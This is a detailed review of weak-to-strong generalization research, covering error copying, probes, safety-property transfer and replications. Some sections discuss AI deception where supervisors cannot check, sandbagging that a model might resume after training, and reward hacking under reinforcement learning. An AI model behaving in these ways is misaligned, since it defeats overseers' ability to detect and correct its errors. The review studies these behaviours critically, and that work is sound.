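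The student's agreement with its supervisor, minus the supervisor's accuracy, equals the rate at which the student copies the supervisor's mistakes minus the rate at which it gets wrong what the supervisor got right. So when agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student copies more mistakes than it adds. Burns and colleagues often found this with naive fine-tuning, and they report high agreement for all three kinds of task and all model sizes. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. Because these were yes-or-no questions, the student must have corrected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes in those cases.

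Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels and the researchers hadn't stopped their training early. They suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to learn the errors of smaller pretrained models from limited data. But larger students may also know more of the right answers. On a yes-or-no question that the supervisor gets wrong, answering correctly is the same as not copying the mistake, so the measurement can't separate the two explanations.

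A student can repeat a supervisor's mistake without having copied it, because some questions are hard for every model. The ceiling model never saw the weak labels, so it provides a useful baseline. If it is wrong on 30% of the questions that the supervisor gets wrong, a student that repeats 60% of the supervisor's mistakes has probably copied only about half of the mistakes it repeats. Chess gives clearer evidence, since most positions offer many wrong moves and two models are less likely to choose the same one by chance.

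Overall agreement is harder to interpret without this split. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that agreement fell from 0.90 for small students to 0.87 for large ones with its baseline method, and from 0.88 to 0.75 with bootstrapping. It interprets the larger drop as a sign of better generalization, but lower agreement could also mean more new mistakes. Making the split requires only a modest number of correct answers. Estimating *c* with a standard error of about 5 points takes roughly 100 of the supervisor's mistakes, which means checking about 330 answers from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time.

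Trainers can also compare the student and supervisor before weak-to-strong training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether differences in what the two models get right explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after learning from a supervisor with 70%. If their errors were independent, at least one model would be right on 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% of the questions, leaving plenty of room for the student to improve by combining what both have learned. If the student were right only where the supervisor was, at least one would be right on only 70%. The paper tests whether similarity between the models predicts the student's gain, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks.

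### Equal accuracy, different errors

The linear classifiers trained on SciQ showed that how much a student copies depends on which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues also tested other kinds of error on several language tasks. They started with correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy, using a different method each time to choose which labels to flip.

| Where the wrong labels fall | What a student would need to reproduce them |
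|---|---|
| On the weak model's own mistakes | A sense of what the weak model can't do |
| On random examples | Nothing would work on new examples |
| On the longest examples, or on the shortest | A measure of length |
| On the examples where the ceiling model is least confident | A sense of which examples are hard |
| On the examples the ceiling model gets right most confidently | The habit of reversing its surest answers |

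A language model can easily detect a question's length. If the wrong labels fall on the longest questions, a student can fit every label by reversing the correct answer on those questions and answering the rest correctly.

PGR varied widely between the sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training, because they could learn the task but not the errors. With a weak model's errors, students often improved at first and then overfitted. They overfitted much faster when the wrong labels fell on the longest examples. The confidence loss could help even with errors that were easy to imitate.

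Because label accuracy was the same throughout, these differences must come from the pattern of errors. The experiment doesn't show which pattern real supervisors produce, and Burns and colleagues warn that choosing a harmless pattern, such as random noise, would make it easy to get impressive results. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about choosing between several supervisors, because in its theory only part of a supervisor's error passes to the student.

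### Writing the weak label into the prompt

Burns and colleagues also made imitation as easy as possible by putting the weak model's prediction in every prompt, where the student could read it. They added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", depending on the prediction, followed by "What do you think?"

Nearly all of the weak-to-strong gain disappeared. The average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003 with naive fine-tuning, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8. The confidence loss still produced a real gain on several tasks, but its average PGR is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

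The students presumably knew as much about the tasks as before, since only the added sentence had changed. So a strong model can learn to imitate its supervisor despite its own knowledge when imitation is easy enough. But this experiment is an extreme case. It doesn't show how hard a supervisor must be to predict before the student starts to use its own knowledge, or how hard human judgements would be for a future model to predict.

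Trainers could use a similar intervention to check an ordinary student. If they suspect that the student has learned a particular quirk, they can change the suspected cue while leaving the right answer the same. For example, they could pad a short question with irrelevant text, or replace "correct" with "incorrect" in the added sentence. If the student's answers often change, the student is relying on the cue. This check needs no correct labels, but it can find only the quirks that someone thinks to test.

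### Drawing out knowledge or teaching something new

Even when a student copies few of its supervisor's mistakes, the weak labels may have elicited knowledge it already had or taught it a new skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines this distinction operationally and describes it as essential for safety and for evaluating what models can do.

A gain over the supervisor isn't enough to show elicitation. A student with no relevant knowledge can average out the supervisor's random errors if it has enough labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student can also beat its supervisor in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, if the supervisor's penalty was too small and the student's compensates. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong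 Generalization* (2026), other theories explain the gain by the student's greater capacity or by early stopping. None of these explanations requires the student to have known the answers beforehand.

A rough calculation suggests that weak labels can't teach very much. If a yes-or-no label is right 70% of the time and its errors are random, it carries about 0.12 bits of information about the correct answer. Ten thousand such labels carry about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. That is far too little to teach a model chemistry, but singling out one of 4,000 concepts the model already has takes only about 12 bits. The model could still learn something new, because the questions also contain information and some new rules are short. For example, a model can know what the sun is without knowing the preference of the person who likes poems about the sun, and that preference is a short rule.

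The two can also occur together. Moniri and Hassani show in another model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher while pretraining supplies harder ones that the teacher can't capture.

### What prompting can show

If a prompt with a few examples works as well as fine-tuning, the model probably had the knowledge already. On many of the seven tasks tested in the 2023 study, prompting the largest models with five correct examples worked nearly as well as fine-tuning them. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits, which can be enough to show the model which question to answer and in what form, but not to teach it science.

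Prompts with weak labels also worked well for the largest students, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, only 17% of five-example prompts have all their labels right, so the model often has to recognize the task from examples that contradict each other. Burns and colleagues found that weak labels gave worse results than correct ones here too, so prompting doesn't remove the problem of imperfect supervision.

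Wen and colleagues, whose unsupervised method performed nearly as well as training on correct labels, cite further evidence that models already have the relevant knowledge. In earlier research, models generated text almost identically before and after post-training, and most of the differences were in words that affect style. Other studies found internal signs of whether a model's reasoning was correct.

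None of this shows where the knowledge came from. A model might do well because its pretraining data included people's answers to similar questions, and Burns and colleagues suspect that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning. The image experiment with AlexNet avoids this problem. Prompting also gives only a lower limit on a model's knowledge. Small models did poorly with the same prompts, which could mean that they lacked the knowledge or that they couldn't use the examples.

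### What linear probes can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays unchanged. If the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, the activations contain information about which is which. Burns and colleagues used probes on the final layer and averaged the results over some of their language tasks:

- A probe trained with correct labels on the original pretrained model reached 72%.
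- After they had fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe trained with correct labels reached 78%.
- Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore closed 60% of the gap between the first figure and the last. The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly trained student's own answers, so the student's activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its output did. Burns and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which models trained on biased data gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well. They suggest a two-stage method that would first use weak labels to make the concept easier to read, then extract it with a simpler technique. In the experiment, the second stage used correct labels, so an overseer without them couldn't reach 78% this way.

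The rise from 72% to 78% fits elicitation, but it has other possible explanations. A linear probe misses information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Fine-tuning may have made such information easier to read or taught the model something new. A useful control would be to fine-tune another copy of the model on randomly shuffled labels and then train the same kind of probe. If accuracy rose just as much, the weak labels couldn't be the reason.

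In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues froze both the supervisor and the student and trained only a new output layer for each. On the language tasks, the results followed a similar pattern to full fine-tuning, but with lower accuracy. Because the rest of the network was frozen, the weak labels couldn't create new internal features. They determined only how the output layer combined features from pretraining. Establishing what full fine-tuning adds is harder. Awano and Suzuki prove that it can bring out a partly learned feature, but their proof covers only small artificial networks.

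### Following the gain through pretraining

If the student's advantage comes from pretraining, a model that has had very little pretraining should lack it. Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The task was to predict which of two replies people or an AI judge had preferred, using one dataset about helpfulness (HH-RLHF) and another about harmlessness (CAI-Harmless). Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 with weak labels and 4,000 for testing. Each student trained for one pass, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

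When the student was one of Pythia's first 15 checkpoints, it showed essentially no gain over the supervisor. Accuracy improved with later checkpoints and eventually levelled off, though it continued to fluctuate. The pattern was similar for both models and both datasets.

Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, which implies a sudden change, but they also write that performance "progressively improves". A student whose accuracy climbs steadily from 50% to 70% will overtake a supervisor with 60% accuracy at a single point, so the gain can appear suddenly even if the student's progress is smooth. The spacing of the checkpoints also matters, because Pythia's developers saved them much more often near the start of training, and the first 15 cover less than 3% of it.

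The study's main strength is that it varies the amount of pretraining while keeping the student's architecture and size the same, so it shows that a large network isn't enough, at least with a few thousand labels. However, the supervisor also stays the same, so an early checkpoint is "strong" only in size and may know less than the model teaching it. Such a student might do just as badly with correct labels. To find out when learning from weak labels begins to work, we would need to compare each student with a ceiling model trained from the same checkpoint on correct labels.

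Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on the final layer of each checkpoint and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the weakly trained students. The table covers the first 50 checkpoints. *R*² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. The last column uses the model's ordinary evaluation loss instead of probe accuracy.

| Model and dataset | *R*² with probe accuracy | *R*² with evaluation loss |
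|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases and about equal in the other. For OLMo on harmlessness, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the checkpoints, was slightly stronger for the evaluation loss than for the probe (0.47 against 0.39 in absolute value). Yao and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong training works once the model represents the relevant concept in a form a linear classifier can detect.

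That conclusion is plausible, but these correlations are limited evidence for it. Many abilities improve together early in pretraining, and any of them would correlate with student accuracy. The paper also describes the students in two ways, as fine-tuned models and as a linear output layer on a frozen model. If the models were frozen, the student and the probe were both linear classifiers on the same network, so we would expect their accuracies to rise together.

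The study also does not show whether pretraining gave the model the answers or only features that made the task quicker to learn. Prompting each checkpoint with a few examples could help distinguish these possibilities. If prompting began to work at about the same checkpoint as weak-to-strong training, that would suggest the training elicits what the model already knows. If weak-to-strong training worked much earlier, the students would more likely be learning part of the task from the labels.

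## Transferring safety properties, and behaviour the supervisor cannot check

A student can become more accurate than its supervisor without becoming fairer, more honest or harder to fool. Weak labels on film reviews show which reviews are favourable, but not how the student should handle a review reworded to mislead it, or whether it may repeat a stranger's phone number from its training data. Researchers therefore need separate tests of whether such properties pass from supervisor to student. It is harder still to find out whether a student that behaves well where its supervisor can judge it behaves differently elsewhere.

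### Fairness, robustness and privacy

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four properties with Pythia models. In the main experiments, a model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million.

- For fairness, the models predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Unfairness is the difference between the shares of men and women for whom a model predicts "yes".
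- For robustness to unfamiliar text, they judged the sentiment of sentences rewritten in other styles, for instance with Shakespearean words.
- For adversarial robustness, they did six language tasks on texts altered to cause mistakes.
- For privacy, they trained on emails from the company Enron. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a training text and measured how much of the rest it reproduced.

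Each property has its own regularizer, a change to training that encourages it. The fairness regularizer adds

λ(*a* − *ā*)*f*(*x*)

to the loss for each person, where *a* is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, *ā* is the average of *a*, *f*(*x*) is the model's output and λ sets the strength. If the two groups are equally large, a "yes" costs 0.5λ for a member of the first group and earns 0.5λ for a member of the second. As written, this term keeps rewarding the model after the two shares are equal, so too high a λ would reverse the disparity.

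For adversarial robustness, the models train on both original and altered texts. For robustness to unfamiliar text, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent each word. For privacy, they limit how far any single example can move the model's weights and add noise to each update.

They trained the models with no regularizer, with one for the supervisor only, or with one for both models. The table shows when the student did better than its supervisor on the property being tested.

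| Property | No regularizer | Supervisor only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to unfamiliar text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Robustness to unfamiliar text transferred most like ordinary accuracy. An unregularized student scored 75% after training with a regularized supervisor that scored 72%. Adversarial robustness transferred less reliably. Regularizing the supervisor raised its score from 71% to 78%, and its student also improved but no longer beat it. When both models were regularized, the student beat its supervisor again, except when the supervisor was a 70-million-parameter model.

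A more accurate student isn't necessarily fairer by this measure, since a student that predicted every income correctly would reproduce whatever gap between men and women exists in the census data. An unregularized student became fairer when its supervisor was fairer, but it only matched the supervisor. The largest reported improvement is 3 percentage points, or 60% of the unfairness, which implies a drop from about 5 points to 2. Across fairness and adversarial robustness, the regularizers reduced accuracy by at most 1.5%.

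On privacy, regularizing the supervisor lowered the share of text it reproduced from 18% to 14%, but its student's share fell only from 45% to 44%. Regularizing the student as well lowered the student's share to 26%, still well above the supervisor's. This is unsurprising because the measure depends on what a model memorizes from its own training text, and larger models memorize more. Regularizing the supervisor doesn't limit how strongly each example affects the student. Even the strong ceiling was no more private than the supervisor, so there was no performance gap to recover.

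The student in the last column of the table had its own regularizer, so that column doesn't show how much the supervisor contributed. None of the three strategies pairs a regularized student with an ordinary supervisor. If that student did just as well, the improvement would come from the student's training alone. This may not matter to someone who just wants a fair classifier. The fairness regularizer needs only each person's sex and the model's own output, so it works without correct labels.

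### Toxicity and harmlessness

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) uses tasks intended to be closer to real alignment than the usual binary classification. It reports that students beat their supervisors on all three tasks. According to an earlier version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024), GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large, on safety and legal reasoning. The legal task was to identify issues of citizens' privacy. In the toxicity test, the students continued given texts, and their continuations were significantly less toxic than their supervisors'.

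The students may already have written less toxic text before training, which testing them at that stage would show. The models are also old and close in size, so the study provides little evidence about wide gaps between supervisor and student. Gains in harmlessness can also be confined to one dataset, as they were with Le and colleagues' reward models.

### Mistakes where the supervisor can't see them

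An average score can hide the most worrying failure, in which the student's mistakes concentrate on questions its supervisor can't judge. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They looked for it in a common situation, where a model has to satisfy two partly conflicting goals, such as being harmless and helpful.

They used pairs of responses from the harmlessness dataset CAI-Harmless and proceeded in four steps:

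1. They train the supervisor and a copy of the strong model on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs. A model "knows" a test pair if it gives the correct response a probability of at least 75%.
2. They train a reference student on the supervisor's labels for another 4,000 pairs, with harmlessness as the only goal.
3. They train a second student on the same labels plus a conflicting goal.
4. Among 4,000 test pairs, they find the ones that the reference student gets right and the second student gets wrong. These are the answers lost to the conflict.

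The deception score is the share of lost correct answers that are on pairs the strong copy gets right and the supervisor doesn't. If the student loses 200 correct answers because of the conflict, and 80 of them are on such pairs, the score is 0.40.

The researchers created the conflict in two ways. In the explicit version, whenever the student ranks the harmful response higher during training, an extra loss pushes it further in that direction. In the implicit version, the student also trains on 4,000 pairs in which people preferred the more helpful response.

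With GPT-2 and OPT models as reward models, nearly all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. For a given supervisor, the score rose as the student became more capable. For a given student, it fell as the supervisor improved. The pattern held for probability thresholds between 70% and 85%. It also appeared in preference training with DPO and a related method, SimPO, where the student learns which response the supervisor prefers but not how confident the supervisor is. With SimPO, however, students of the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their supervisors even without a conflict, so there was no weak-to-strong gain for a conflict to reduce.

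A small experiment applied the same method to honesty, defined as declining to answer questions that have no answer. GPT-2 models were trained on 400 weakly labelled examples of honesty and 2,000 examples of helpfulness, which rewarded giving the user information. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of lost answers here. But some loss of honesty was to be expected with five times as many examples rewarding the opposite behaviour, and a test set of 400 is too small for detailed comparisons.

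### Deception or ordinary error

The score measures where mistakes occur, and ordinary training could produce the same pattern of mistakes. If the lost answers were spread at random, the score would equal the share of test pairs that the strong copy knows and the supervisor doesn't. This share grows with the student's ability, so the score would rise even without deception. Yang and colleagues found that, with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, the score rose faster than the share. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

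But lost answers are unlikely to be random, because a conflicting goal most easily overturns answers the student was unsure about. These tend to be answers on which the supervisor gave poor guidance. In the paper's case study, the user asks how to steal electricity. The supervisor gives the harmless response a probability of 43%, and the strong copy gives it 99%. The reference student gives it 53%, and the conflict lowers this to 30%, a shift of about 0.97 on the logit scale. If better supervision had brought the student to 80%, the same shift would have left it at 60%, and the answer would still have been right.

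The explicit conflict makes this more likely by design. Its extra loss applies only to pairs the student gets wrong, and a student trained on weak labels is most often wrong where its supervisor is wrong. Every pair the supervisor gets wrong counts as one it doesn't "know", because the 75% threshold refers to the correct response.

Yang and colleagues also compared the strong copy trained on correct labels with students trained on weak labels alone, without a conflict. The mistakes that the students added were again concentrated on pairs that only the strong copy knew, and more so for stronger students. They acknowledge that wrong weak labels could explain this. When the gap between the models is larger, there are more pairs on which the supervisor's wrong labels mislead a student that could have answered correctly, and Burns and colleagues had already found that students overfit to such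 labels most when the gap was wide.

The attempted remedies don't settle the question either. Training only on labels that were correct and confident left the score about as high. The researchers suggest that the student might infer the supervisor's limits from the kinds of examples that remain. A simpler explanation is that the filter removes all guidance on the difficult pairs, so the student's answers there stay easy to overturn. Giving uncertain labels less weight also helped little. Adding a model between supervisor and student lowered the score somewhat, as we would expect if that model labels some of the difficult pairs better than the supervisor does.

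One useful control would be to calculate the score for two students trained identically except for the random seed. They would also disagree on some pairs, mostly those near 50%, and because each experiment was a single run, this control is needed to show how much of the score appears without any conflict. A second control would compare only answers about which the reference student was equally confident. If the conflict still overturned more of them where the supervisor was ignorant, the student's uncertainty couldn't be the whole explanation. Even then, the student might be responding to some feature of difficult questions. Showing deception would require changing only what the student believes about its supervisor's knowledge and finding that the student's behaviour changes.

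The measured weakness is still a problem for an overseer, because mistakes on questions the supervisor can't judge are hard to detect whatever their cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Expert labels on a sample of the difficult questions should reduce ordinary errors. They may not fix a model that tracks what its overseer knows, as the human simulator would, because it could behave well only on the questions that experts check.

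### Confidence as a warning sign

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for a signal that predicts such failures. Llama-3.2-3B supervised Llama-3.1-8B on harmlessness data from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The supervisor learned from human preferences by either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, and the student learned from the supervisor's labels by either fine-tuning or RLAIF. Running these four training pipelines on both datasets gave eight settings.

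Their "blind-spot deception" score is the share of the student's mistakes that it makes confidently while the supervisor is unsure. In the main results, this means that the student gives the correct response a probability below 25% and the supervisor gives it between 25% and 75%. Like the earlier score, this one doesn't measure intent, but it excludes mistakes on which the supervisor was also confidently wrong. It also doesn't require a conflicting goal or a strong model trained on correct labels.

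The best predictor of the blind-spot score was the variance of the student's confidence on the same prompt over three rounds of labelling by the supervisor. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.93 across the eight settings, and 0.89 without the most extreme one. In that setting, RLHF followed by RLAIF on PKU-SafeRLHF, 45.7% of the student's mistakes were blind-spot mistakes. The rank correlation was 0.83 for an upper bound on the student's error and 0.60 for the covariance between the two models' confidence. The bound does not assume a convex class, so it gets worse as the misfit grows.

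The setting with the highest variance isn't always the worst. On HH-RLHF, the student with the highest variance (0.050) had a blind-spot score of 7.3%, while another with a variance of 0.041 scored 16.2%. Both students learned by RLAIF, and only their supervisors' training differed. Osooli and colleagues conclude that it also matters where the supervisor is uncertain, and they call the correlations exploratory.

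A stronger reason for caution is that the students had learned little about which response people preferred. They made between 2,339 and 2,802 mistakes on 5,000 test pairs, so they were right only 44% to 53% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The experiment therefore shows where confident guesses go wrong, but it hardly tests students that have surpassed their supervisors.

The predictor also overlaps with what it predicts. Each confidence value refers to the response the supervisor preferred in that round, so a value of 0.9 becomes 0.1 if the supervisor's preference flips. The variance is therefore high when the student is confident and the supervisor is uncertain. A blind-spot mistake requires the same combination plus a wrong answer, which these students gave about half the time.

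One of the paper's numbers must also be wrong. The paper reports that the student in the most extreme setting had an average confidence of 0.502 across the test pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.117. But its confidence was below 0.10 on at least 462 of the 5,000 pairs. With that average, those pairs alone would make the standard deviation at least 0.122. Before relying on the variance as a warning, someone would need to test it on students that clearly beat their supervisors. Osooli and colleagues haven't yet tried using it to stop training or choose between models.

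### Removing deliberate underperformance

Researchers can avoid the question of intent by training a model to misbehave in a known way and then trying to undo it. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues did this in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). They trained capable models to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then tried to restore the models' performance with only weaker models as supervisors. Because the researchers had created the underperformance themselves, they knew the models could do better, which researchers can't be sure of in most weak-to-strong experiments.

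When the supervisor was moderately weaker than the student, fine-tuning on the supervisor's solutions restored nearly all of the student's performance. When it was much weaker, fine-tuning alone was not enough, but adding reinforcement learning closed the remaining gap. The order matters because fine-tuning disrupts the student's sandbagging, which gives reinforcement learning better attempts to reward. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning almost always led to reward hacking.

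This is encouraging because imperfect demonstrations removed behaviour that the supervisor might not have detected. But a habit that researchers trained into a model may be easier to remove than one that arose on its own. The method also works reliably only if the model can't distinguish training from deployment. A model that could might perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards, and researchers couldn't tell this from its training scores.

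## Testing whether the gains hold up in other models and conditions

Outsiders can't rerun the 2023 experiments exactly because the models aren't public, but they can follow the same procedure with open models and see whether students still beat their supervisors. They can also vary the conditions, such as the capability gap between the two models or the kind of data the supervisor labels.

### The same experiment with open models

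EleutherAI used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets, most of them from the 2023 study. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that had a performance gap to recover.

These students trained with the confidence loss, so that result isn't a pure test of naive fine-tuning. In a direct comparison, the confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, it would do better on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. But tests that also account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so on some datasets where the confidence loss did worse, the gap was probably larger than its typical advantage elsewhere. EleutherAI calls the evidence for a benefit weak, which suggests that the basic gain doesn't depend on the confidence loss.

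The 2023 results would also predict a small effect. If pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size, as EleutherAI assumes, the student had about 256 times as much compute as its supervisor. In 2023, the confidence loss had its largest effect when the student had about ten million times as much.

None of EleutherAI's other additions consistently helped. The group tried training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's labels, penalizing uncertain predictions, and leaving out examples on which the student was already confident. It also trained simple classifiers on the student's activations and used them to drop or replace doubtful labels. This did worse than plain training on many datasets. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. A few failed additions are weak evidence for that, since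 each used the model's knowledge in only one way.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* covers more models, with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. The students, which also trained with the confidence loss, averaged 75.1% over 15 tasks before training and 82.5% afterwards. Their supervisors averaged 79.2% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the students recovered about 46% of the average gap.

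### How far apart the two models should be

In the 2023 experiments, PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell on chess. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports that its method worked better when the supervisor and student were closer in size. A 7B student improved much more with a 7B supervisor than with a 1.5B one. That may only mean that better supervisors produce better students, and a supervisor the same size as its student isn't a weak one. The paper also found larger gains when a 3B model supervised a 7B model than when a 1.5B model supervised a 3B model. It attributes this to the larger student, but the supervisor was larger too.

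The number of labels can matter as much as the gap in ability between teacher and student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when that gap was large. An experiment with a fixed number of labels could therefore find a gain that would disappear with more labels.

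Two models can also be equally far apart in accuracy but differ in how many mistakes they share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this by comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

On yes-or-no questions, independent models with accuracies of 70% and 75% would agree 60% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. (The full measure also uses the models' probabilities.)

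Students improved most on tasks where they had been least similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. A student that starts out much less accurate than its supervisor both answers differently and has more to gain, which probably explains much of the original correlation. The remaining correlation is statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the variation left after that control.

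The paper argues that students also learn new things from their supervisors. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the trained student was right 42.2% of the time. The paper attributes all of these correct answers to the supervisor, but a second ceiling model trained with a different random seed would also get some of them right. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the supervisor contributed.

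Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, models may gain less from training on each other's outputs. But the researchers compared models of roughly equal ability, so the trend may not apply to a weak supervisor and a much stronger student.

### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

In the standard experiment, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests supervisors on data that differs from their training data. AlexNet supervised the DINO model ViT-B/8 on animal photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ordinary ImageNet photographs for comparison.

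| Images | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Three supervisors, averaged | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

The naive student gained 12 points over its supervisor on ImageNet but at most 3 on the shifted data, where its average PGR was 1.8%. Some of this difference may come from the tasks themselves. The paper's tests on damaged ImageNet photographs are a closer comparison because the classes stay the same, and the student often did worse than its supervisor there too.

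RAVEN, the paper's own method, uses several supervisors trained with different random seeds. The student first learns from examples that all the supervisors label the same way. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating the weight of each supervisor's labels. In most runs the best supervisor ended up with the highest weight, although the student had no correct labels to identify it. RAVEN raised the average PGR from 10.4% with equal weights to 16.1%. The paper calls this a 55% improvement, but RAVEN's students were still 24 to 42 points below their ceilings.

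The results for text are less clear. When Qwen2.5-0.5B supervised Qwen2.5-7B on Amazon reviews, the naive student's PGR was 53% for familiar reviewers and 30% for new ones. But the student gained more on the new reviewers, 1.35 points compared with 0.90. PGR was lower for them because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was more than twice as wide. The shifted test also used more training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. *Trust Functions* (2026) approaches the problem by using a model's internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust.

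### Misleading patterns in the data

A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually predicts the right answer without determining it. In photographs, cows often stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can learn to classify the background instead of the animal. It then fails on the minority of pictures that break the pattern, such as a cow in a desert.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how the share of such minority examples affects the gain. In its linear model, a student with enough labels beats its supervisor if this share is the same in the training data of both. When the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels.

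They then tested pairs of pretrained image models on four datasets. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, students consistently gained if their data were equally skewed, but the gain shrank as their data became more balanced.

An invented example shows why balancing only the student's data can hurt. Suppose a supervisor labels 95% of typical pictures and 60% of minority pictures correctly. If 5% of the student's pictures are minority examples, about 7% of the weak labels are wrong. If half are minority examples, 22.5% of the labels are wrong, and most of the errors are on the minority examples.

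Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training. It keeps only the examples on which the student is most confident and uses the loss

(1 − *p*<sup>*q*</sup>)/*q*,

where *p* is the student's probability for the weak label and *q* is between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At larger values, the loss puts less pressure on a student that confidently rejects a label. Burns and colleagues had found no significant benefit from this generalized cross-entropy, but they hadn't combined it with this kind of selection.

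The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by a relative 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. On Waterbirds, where the background misleadingly suggests the type of bird, accuracy on the worst group rose by a relative 21%. Selecting confident examples added about 3 to 5 percentage points to average accuracy. The new loss added about 1 to 3.5 points when the student's data were skewed, but only 0.5 to 1 point when the supervisor's data were skewed. The 70 comparisons reuse five image models, so they are far from independent, and the method still needs testing on language.

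### Nine AI agents search for a better method

The April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues reported by far the highest PGR. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known approaches: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, eliciting answers without a supervisor, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best PGR they reached with these approaches was 0.23.

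Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and could run experiments, share findings and code, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

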